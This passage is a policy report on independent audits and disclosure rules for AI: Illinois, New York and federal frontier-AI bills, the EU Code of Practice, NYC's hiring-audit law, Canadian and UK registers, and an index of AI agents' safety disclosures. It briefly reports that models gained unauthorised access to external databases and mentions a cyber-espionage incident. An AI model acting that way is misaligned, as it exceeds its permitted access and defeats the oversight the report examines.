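- The state could inspect the unredacted report on request.
- The verifier, not the company, would publish the summary, within 60 days of finishing the report.
- From 2029, companies could hire only verifiers that the state had accredited. The state could bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs at frontier developers for a period afterwards.

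The public would get less under A11636 than in Illinois, however. The bill requires only a summary and exempts the full report from public records requests, while Illinois also requires a redacted copy. Giving the state the full report and everyone else a redacted version would serve readers better than either approach. New York bills lapse at the end of the two-year session, so supporters will have to reintroduce A11636 if it doesn't pass by the end of December 2026.

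### Congress and Virginia

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, both members of Congress, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft combined twice-yearly audits of the leading developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected to it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

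*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills. They put the safety rules into a separate measure, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The act would set national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

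*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article criticising the bill in the opinion newsletter amuse on X, gives the most detailed account of these tiers. A large developer would have an annual audit of whether it followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed organisation to assess continually whether the framework, if followed perfectly, would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This assessor could object to the absurdly high weapons threshold that an Illinois auditor might have to accept.

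The FRONTIER Act could also replace the state laws. Trahan's office told Saxena that the issues covered by the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. Illinois's Act already lets a developer follow a designated federal law instead of the state law, provided that the federal one requires audits at least as strict.

The congressional proposals have not yet become law, according to Tam's *United States*, an overview for companies that build or buy AI. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

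Virginia has taken the smallest step. According to DLA Piper, its recently enacted SB 384 directs state officials to evaluate the feasibility and effects of a system of independent verification organisations. The law imposes no new duties on developers.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in Illinois, so the EU rules cover more models. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when the code came out. Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

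Under the code, a developer must assess a model's systemic risks before putting it on the EU market. The developer must do its own testing and also bring in qualified independent external evaluators. No US law in force requires developers to bring in such evaluators.

Under one of the code's two exceptions, a developer does not need outside evaluators if it can show that the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the full process. This spares developers from repeating the same tests on every minor update, but it relies on their own comparison of the two models. A small update can also change behaviour in unexpected ways that an outside evaluator might have found.

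The other exception applies when a developer has searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The shortage of evaluators makes this exception easier to qualify for. A developer that offers poor access or too little time may also qualify because it attracts no good applicants, unless the regulator asks why nobody applied.

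A developer that uses an exception has to justify it in a model report to the European Commission's AI Office. The report should also include any available reports from the outside evaluators. Developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive information. The EU regulator can therefore learn much more than the public, whereas Illinois officials may get the same redacted report as everyone else.

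The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, far more than the Illinois penalties.

### The White House Accord and the companies' pledges

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, it describes four layers of control: the company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board oversees the reports.

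The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't name auditors, specify what they should test, or put a federal agency in charge of compliance. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* adds that each company will aim to have its board committee meet by the same January date. So the auditors may be hired a month before the companies settle the standards that the auditors will check. This could work well if the auditors help find gaps in the drafts, but they could also end up only checking compliance with whatever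 standards the companies choose.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for a law or for its competitors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The first result is OpenAI's November pilot with four outside groups, but their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested.

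An embedded evaluator could learn about a problem while a model is still in training, which an annual auditor probably would not. But no law requires either company to keep its evaluators, give them any particular access or let them publish. The FRONTIER Act or California's executive order might eventually make these promises legally binding. Until then, a company under commercial pressure can limit what its evaluators can do when their questions become inconvenient.

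### The dispute over compulsory audits

Supporters of compulsory audits point to AI companies' record of assessing themselves. Scott Wisor, policy director at the advocacy group Secure AI Project, complains that the companies "grade their own homework" (quoted by the blog anintent). Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of SB 315, wants safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. GovAI notes that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, and that models have gained unauthorised access to external databases. This happened while the companies had their own safety procedures in place.

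That record justifies outside scrutiny, but an annual audit might not have prevented the incidents, because an auditor who visits once a year could easily miss a test environment misconfigured between visits. A better argument for the audit is that it would show whether the company followed its written procedures for isolating tests.

Opponents object that nobody yet knows how to do these audits properly. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Illinois law relies on a profession that does not exist. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no agreed standards exist for frontier AI. Industry groups had already raised this problem in comments to the US telecommunications agency.

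This objection applies less to the Illinois audit, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, and whether the right executive approved a release, without a universal definition of a safe model. Auditors already do similar work on financial controls. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act much like accounting firms. Cooley points out that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits. The lack of standards is a much bigger problem for the FRONTIER Act, whose assessors would have to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

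Some critics worry more about the shortage of auditors. The newsletter amuse on X compares the FRONTIER Act to a bridge inspection system in which only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months. The delay would work like a ban, and new companies would be the first to run out of money. The bill's drafters anticipated some of this and would have the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, examine the market for assessors every year. In Illinois, a shortage can't delay a release because no release depends on the audit, but it could still lead to hurried audits by firms that know much more about accounting than about AI.

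The cost objection is weak for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs up to $600,000, which is about 0.12% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois covers. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315, according to Malackowski and Malackowski, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has also endorsed a federal requirement. Their support may be sincere, but it also has a commercial advantage. In a September paper, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) warns of "regulatory moats", rules that established companies can afford and newcomers can't. The Illinois revenue threshold reduces that danger, though a start-up that grows quickly would have to prepare for an audit at an awkward time.

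The objection that audits will turn into box-ticking is the hardest to answer. The blog anintent argues that once an auditor has to approve a framework under a state law, the framework becomes a "compliance artifact", written under different incentives. Legal risk might be one of those incentives. The law firm Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become roadmaps for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and suggests that companies review the role of legal privilege in audits. A cautious lawyer might well tell a developer to promise less in its framework so that the auditor finds fewer violations, and the public would then get clean audit reports about weaker commitments.

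Under SB 315, a company's framework is public, and the company must publish a justification for any material change. Because outsiders would notice, these rules would deter a company from suddenly weakening its framework, but probably not from writing a vague one in the first place. The New York bill would partly address this by requiring its verifier to point out where a framework lacks detail. Letting the assessor judge whether the framework is good enough would go further, but it brings back the problem of standards. For now, lawmakers have to choose between a narrow audit that people can do today and a broader one that would tell the public more but that few people know how to do.

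Others think that even good independent audits require too little of the companies. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough. Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab and used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, doubts that outside testers can change a company's behaviour without other tools. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that she cites the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. The September paper she co-wrote adds that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.

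Bogen also asks what happens when an evaluator finds a problem. Under the Illinois law, the company publishes the finding, with any redactions it can justify, and may have to pay a fine. The company can keep the model on the market, because the law gives neither the auditor nor the state the power to withdraw it.

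## What organisations that use AI must publish, and whether they do

The laws for frontier developers are too new for anyone to know how well companies will comply, but some rules for deployers have a longer record. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that makes employers publish independent audits of their hiring software, and researchers and state officials have checked whether employers comply. Canada and the UK have rules for government departments, while the EU's much broader rules don't apply yet.

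### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts applicants for jobs or promotions. It applies if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a person's conclusion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the public can read a summary of the results.

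The audit tests only for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, so it is much narrower than a safety audit. It doesn't cover age or disability, and the auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool picks good workers. But the law does require an independent audit before use and a public result, a combination that no law yet imposes on frontier developers.

Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), auditors must be independent, which excludes anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, helped to develop or distribute the tool, or has a financial interest in either company. The department keeps no list of approved auditors. The employer hires an auditor itself, much as the Gujarat factories did, or relies on an audit that the vendor arranged.

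The published summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and how each group fared. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) also requires employers to notify applicants at least 10 business days before using the tool.

An employer that has never used a tool has no records of its own to audit. The guidance lets it use other employers' records, or test data if there are too few real records. An audit done before first use may therefore provide no information about how the employer's own applicants will fare.

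### The impact ratio, and the lack of a pass mark

The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 200 women (20%) and 90 of 300 men (30%). The impact ratio for women is

0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67.

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

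Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The tool in the example would have had to select 48 women instead of 40 to reach 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

Local Law 144 does not set 0.8, or any other figure, as a pass mark. The employer must publish the 0.67 but may keep using the tool under this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Some auditors add their own verdicts. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes one who declared that tools had "passed", even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers found no published audit by that auditor in which a tool had failed.

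Missing data can change the ratio greatly. Suppose another 50 people in the example applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/250, or 16%, and the ratio would drop to 0.53. If the tool selected all 50 instead, the rate would be 90/250, or 36%, and the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to real audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the worst case, which they concede is unlikely, 70% of the ratios they could check could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the share would be 28%.

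Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable, since a few applicants provide little evidence, but it means Native American and Pacific Islander applicants often learn nothing from the audit.

About 16% of the reports used test data, and in some of them the auditor used randomly generated scores for invented applicants, which show nothing about the tool. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other employers posted reports on HireVue's hiring software that appeared to contain results from the same analyses. The rules on shared records may allow this, but someone applying to JetBlue can't tell how much of the report concerns JetBlue.

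### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job seeker would. The researchers chose 391 employers at random from a list mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered well-known internships. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked the students' findings, and the magazine Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

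| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The count of notices may be too low, because the students didn't apply for any jobs and couldn't see notices that arrive after an application. The sample is also weak evidence about employers that mostly hire people without degrees.

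Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, spending hundreds of hours over more than a year. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law may not cover much of it.

The city has no central register, so employers choose where to post their reports. Trained students looking for an audit often gave up after clicking through an average of 19 pages. Some employers posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 were followed by a 2024 report, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

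### Why a missing report need not be a breach

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had a duty to publish, so the table does not establish a compliance rate of 5%. Some may not use hiring software of this kind. Others may use it but give a recruiter's opinion equal weight, which puts their use outside the law even if another company with the same tool needs an audit.

Other employers without a report are probably breaking the law. They may never have heard of it, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and kept it secret. An outsider can't tell which, because in every case the website has no report. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, which the researchers couldn't check. One company said it used such tools but had chosen not to use them for jobs in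 New York City.

Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published impact ratio of 0.67 as evidence. The maximum fine for failing to comply is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer's lawyer might therefore cautiously advise risking the fine.

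Some evidence suggests that employers withhold unfavourable audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search.

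In the larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The two findings are compatible, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one puts it in this group. But the 53% figure does show that many employers and vendors publish unflattering numbers.

The legal risk of publishing a bad audit has recently changed. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on a practice's unequal effects. But according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, a New York State law signed in December 2025 expressly recognises claims based on such effects, even where the employer did not intend to discriminate. New York City employers now have less to fear from the federal government but possibly more from lawsuits under state law, so they still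 have a reason to keep a bad audit secret.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and records, and made test calls to 311, the city's complaints line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of those calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law.

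The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. When the state Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and where the companies posted the results. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

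All 32 companies had published something, and the department took their names from lists outside researchers had compiled. The comparison therefore shows that the city overlooked faults in published audits, but it doesn't cover employers that published none.

Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had told the city council that her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this law. She added that it hadn't received a significant number of complaints. The test calls suggest one reason for this, and another is that an applicant who never receives a notice may not know that software rejected her.

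The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, record complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits and consult the technology office. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

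The second refusal matters most, because an employer that publishes nothing is unlikely to attract a complaint. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt's summary of the audit, however, the Comptroller considers such enforcement lawful but rare. DLA Piper, like Timko and Schmidt, tells employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. They may be right, but DLA Piper sells compliance advice and Timko and Schmidt's consultancy sells the audits.

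Some of the law's faults would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep them all on one public page, with each tool's version number and the dates of the data. This would make reports easier to find and stop employers from quietly replacing them. To identify employers that should have published a report and didn't, the city would also need employers to declare which hiring tools they use, including any they consider exempt, and to give a reason for each exemption that officials can check.

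Other lawmakers have mostly avoided audits. The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a Connecticut law, in force from October 2027, that borrows from New York's but replaces the audit with written notices. Illinois was willing to order audits of frontier developers, but for hiring software it also chose notices, along with a ban on AI that has a discriminatory effect. Notices are easier to comply with than audits, but applicants can't learn from them how the tool treats people like them.

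### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act places most obligations on the maker of a system. It classes a system as high-risk if the system is intended for a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, marking exams or deciding on loans, or if it is part of a product that already needs an outside check under other EU rules. The type of system determines who carries out the conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

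| Type of system | Who assesses it? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, public benefits, emergency triage and most other listed uses | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition | The maker, if it fully follows official EU standards; otherwise a notified body, or a public authority for some police and migration systems | 2 December 2027 |
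| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own rules require, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The duties for the listed uses were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, after the European Commission argued that the technical standards weren't ready, so there is no compliance record yet. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their makers change the design significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

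The law requires an assessment of a hiring tool, but the tool's maker may do the testing itself and sign the declaration that the tool complies. The EU's Code of Practice for the most capable models, by contrast, expects developers to bring in outside evaluators.

The triage assistant could fall into two rows of the table. The Act lists emergency triage among the sensitive uses, for which the maker does its own assessment. But software that helps decide a patient's treatment usually also counts as a medical device, and most such devices need a notified body. The vendor would probably have to hire one to examine its quality system and technical file and issue a certificate. The AI Act doesn't require the notified body to publish its findings.

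Before putting most systems from the list of sensitive uses on the market, makers must register them in an EU database. Anyone will be able to look up the maker's name, the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available and the declaration of conformity. If a notified body issued a certificate, the entry includes a copy. Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a section that the public can't see.

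The database could be a single place to find out which systems exist, which New York City lacks. But makers don't have to enter their test results. A job seeker could learn that a company sells a hiring tool in France and declares that it follows the rules, but not how often the tool selects women. None of these entries would count as a published assessment under the definition used for the triage audit.

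Before first using a system, some deployers must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who might be affected, what could go wrong, how staff will supervise the system and what people can do if it harms them. They must then report the results to a national authority.

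Public authorities must register their use of a system in the database and include a summary of this assessment. A bank sends its results only to the authority, so its customers may never see them. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to do the assessment, though it must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. So New York City formally requires considerably more for hiring software than the EU will.

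### Canada's peer reviews

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use software to make or help make decisions about people, such as who gets a visa or a benefit. The Treasury Board, which sets rules for the rest of the government, introduced it in 2019. A department fills in a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which rates the system's impact from level I (little) to level IV (very high). The department must publish the completed questionnaire before launching the system.

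For systems at level II or above, the department must also obtain a peer review. Since 2023, it has had to publish the full review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use. This is close to what patients assessed with the triage assistant need.

The review is weaker than an independent audit, however. The department chooses the reviewer, who may be an academic, a researcher at a non-profit, a paid contractor or an expert from another part of the government. At levels II and III, one reviewer is enough. The department can also skip the review if it publishes the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The directive doesn't give the reviewer an equivalent of the auditor's right to publish, so a department could release a summary that leaves out the reviewer's main criticism.

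The figures suggest that publication is patchy. In April 2024, a team led by Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario released a register of 303 automated tools that Canadian federal bodies had used or tested. At the time, the government's website listed only about 20 impact assessments. Many of the 303 tools probably fall outside the directive, because they don't contribute to decisions about individuals or never got beyond a trial. The compliance rate is therefore unknown, for much the same reason as in New York City. Departments fill in these assessments themselves, so the figures also don't show how many peer reviews the public can read.

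In November 2025, the government opened its own register, listing over 400 AI systems. The register makes it easier to ask why a system has no published assessment. But the directive is an internal government policy without fines, and a department that ignores it mainly risks criticism and pressure from the Treasury Board.

### The UK's transparency records

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. It covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024 and later for some agencies that serve the public. The requirement is government policy rather than law, and it allows exemptions, for instance for national security.

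Each record describes what the tool does, why the department uses it, what data it relies on, how staff supervise it and what risks the department has identified. The department writes the record itself and doesn't need an outside auditor, but journalists can still use the record to work out which questions to ask.

Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the register held only 33 records that January, almost a year after the requirement began. In a National Audit Office survey from autumn 2023, 32 of 87 public bodies said they had already deployed AI, often in more than one tool. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the standard exempts some tools and includes simple algorithms that aren't AI. Departments have added more records since.

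The UK keeps its records in one searchable place, so checking whether a department has published one doesn't take half an hour. But nobody outside the government has a complete list of the tools that should have records. A missing record could therefore mean that the department has no such tool or that it failed to publish, and missing audits in New York City are ambiguous in the same way.

### Waymo's voluntary audits

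Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, voluntarily hired an outside auditor. In November 2025, it announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing two of its programmes (Waymo, 2025). TÜV SÜD had already reviewed how the company works with the emergency services, as Waymo (2024) reported.

One of the two audits concerned Waymo's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its cars are safe enough to drive on public roads without a human driver. TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo manages this argument, including how staff write the claims and find evidence for them. The auditors read policy documents and interviewed employees to see whether staff followed the policies. They concluded that the programme met the international standard ISO 15026-2 and the guidance of AVSC, an industry consortium.

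The other audit covered remote assistance. In a confusing situation, a car can request more information from a human agent, though Waymo says the car stays in control throughout. The auditors reviewed how the company trains its agents and watched them work during a site visit of several days. They found that the programme followed AVSC's recommended practice.

The announcement of Waymo's audits names the auditor, TÜV SÜD, along with the programmes and standards, and outlines the methods, which is more than many companies disclose about outside reviews. It does not include the audit reports or mention any weaknesses, recommendations or disagreements. It also does not state how many people the auditors interviewed, who paid for the work or whether TÜV SÜD could publish without Waymo's permission. It is a press release with favourable conclusions, so it does not count as a published assessment.

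Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, TÜV SÜD's safety case audit covered a process, in this case how Waymo builds and maintains its argument that its cars are safe. TÜV SÜD did not judge whether the cars themselves are safe. Waymo claims that the audit "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence", which is far more than a review of two programmes could establish.

The choice of criteria also calls for some caution, because a company that helped to shape a standard is likely to meet it. AVSC is an industry body, and Waymo's head of safety best practices said in 2024 that the company had "spent years informing industry best practices". However, industry experts are often the only people who know enough to write such guidance.

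Waymo's taxis were already carrying passengers when TÜV SÜD audited the company, so the audits were not pre-deployment checks. The results could still help people decide whether to ride in the taxis, or help a city decide whether to allow them on its streets. Riders and cities would learn more from TÜV SÜD's own reports than from Waymo's announcement.

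## What AI companies have published about outside testing

Waymo published little about its audits beyond the auditor's name and an outline of the work. Most companies that sell AI agents have published even less. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, for example by operating a web browser or editing files. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public information about 30 prominent agents. They found no internal safety results for 25 and no information about third-party testing for 23. They counted third-party testing as documented for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex.

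### How the index chose and examined the agents

The team, whose lead author also led the work on audit cards, began with 95 candidates suggested by AI research tools and compared them with existing lists of agents. To qualify, an agent had to do most of a task by itself, plan towards a general goal, act on the world outside the conversation and adapt to new kinds of task. It also had to be popular or come from a prominent developer, such as a company worth at least $1 billion. The public had to be able to use it for general purposes without programming skills.

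These rules excluded agents built for a single field, such as law, and agents that companies use only internally. The final 30 were 12 chat assistants, 5 agents that operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all. Each researcher handled the same fields for every agent to keep the entries consistent, and at least one colleague reviewed each entry. They disagreed on 37 entries and settled those by discussion. They also had an AI model search for errors and checked its suggestions by hand. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% of them replied, and the team received substantive comments on four agents.

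The researchers read public documents, watched demonstrations and tried some of the products, but they didn't test how the agents behave. They wrote "none found" when they found no public evidence of testing, so the company may still have done some. The index therefore measures what companies publish and can't show how many agents outsiders have tested.

It also describes the situation on 31 December 2025, and companies may have published more since. The team searched mainly in English and Mandarin, so it could have missed documents in other languages. Because the rules favour large companies and popular products, the figures may not hold for the many smaller agents on sale.

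### Why 23 and 3 do not add up to 30

The paper counts 23 agents with no information on third-party testing and three with documented testing, which leaves four that it does not list. The project's online entries for individual agents account for at least two of them. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that an outside organisation, SecureBio, carried out biological tests and red-teaming. The entry for Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, cites a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. Because this information exists, the two agents can't be among the 23, and they are not among the three with documented testing either.

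HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, is probably another. According to Staufer and colleagues, a firm called PacketLabs tried to break into it, but HubSpot has not published the method or the results. That would leave one agent unaccounted for.

The researchers' instructions, which excluded general compliance audits and tests that covered only the underlying model, may explain part of the gap. The evidence for Claude Code comes from a test of its underlying model, so it may not have counted. The instructions do not explain the treatment of ChatGPT Agent, because its entry describes an outside test of the agent itself.

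Between three and seven of the 30 agents (10% to 23%) therefore had some outside testing on record. Even the lower figure may overstate how many had an independent audit, since a single test of one kind of risk could be enough to count.

### What else the companies left out

Third-party testing was one of eight safety fields. The others covered built-in safeguards, isolation from other systems, the risks the company evaluated, its internal results, benchmark scores, rewards or channels for reporting faults, and known incidents. The table shows how often the researchers found no information.

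| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser and device agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

These figures are slightly misleading because an agent with no known incidents seems to be counted as missing information, even though having no incidents is good. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, and its known incidents include a cyber-espionage campaign. ChatGPT Agent has no known incidents, so it has information in only seven.

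The researchers found incidents or reported security concerns for eight agents and none for the other 22. Dropping the incident field would lower the share of missing information only slightly, from 56% to about 54%. But including the field means that nobody should use the number of completed fields to rank companies by safety.

The business platforms have the worst record, and they run with little supervision once a customer has set them up. Many start work automatically, for instance when an email arrives, and may finish before anyone looks. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Developers disclose a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

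Companies were more willing to publish evidence of what their products can do than evidence of their safety. They had published scores for skills such as programming or using a computer for nine of the 30 agents, but often no safety results for the same agents. Eighteen agents had a programme for outsiders to report security faults. Such programmes are useful, but they depend on volunteers finding problems after release, and customers can't learn from them which risks anybody has looked for.

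### American, Chinese and European developers

American companies developed 21 of the 30 agents and Chinese companies five. The other four came from Germany (SAP and n8n), Norway (Opera) and the Cayman Islands (Manus).

At least six of the seven agents with any outside testing on record are American. They are the three with documented outside testing, plus ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and HubSpot's Breeze. This is partly because there are many American agents, and partly because of the habits of Anthropic and OpenAI. The other American developers in the index published little or nothing about third-party tests.

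Only one of the five Chinese agents, from Z.ai, had a published safety framework, and only one had documented compliance with a recognised standard. Across all 30 agents, 15 referred to a safety framework and only five had no documented standard, four of them apparently Chinese. Two native Chinese speakers checked this part, which makes it less likely that the team overlooked Chinese-language documents. Staufer and colleagues still caution that Chinese companies may comply with standards without saying so publicly.

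A company can have a framework or a certificate without an outsider having tested its agents. An American company with several certificates but no published tests may therefore be no better examined than a Chinese company that has neither.

Three European companies are too few for a fair comparison. Most agents built outside the frontier companies and China run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A European company that sells such an agent may be able to cite outside tests that the American developer arranged. Like the triage vendor, though, it would still need tests of what it built around the model.

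### Evaluations of a wider range of models

Other researchers have examined reporting about the underlying models. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers published when they released their models, along with 248 sources that appeared after release. They looked for evaluations in seven areas:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
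- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

They concluded that developers' own reports were sparse and often superficial, and that developers had become less likely to report on bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only the developer knows where its training data came from, what it paid its moderators and how much computing equipment it used.

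The method may exaggerate the difference in quality because the team accepted developers' blog posts and press releases but kept only peer-reviewed papers from its search for outside studies. However, the later sources also included public leaderboards, which rank models by score. The paper's summary calls all 248 later sources third-party, but 17 came entirely from developers and 20 mixed developers' results for their own models with results for other companies' models.

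The study's team looked at joint evaluations with UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research but excluded them because they concern subjects such as biological weapons. This kind of testing matters most for catastrophic risks, so the results can't show whether outside testing for those dangers is common or rare. Some of the researchers disclose that they had worked on models or evaluations in the sample, which is a conflict of interest.

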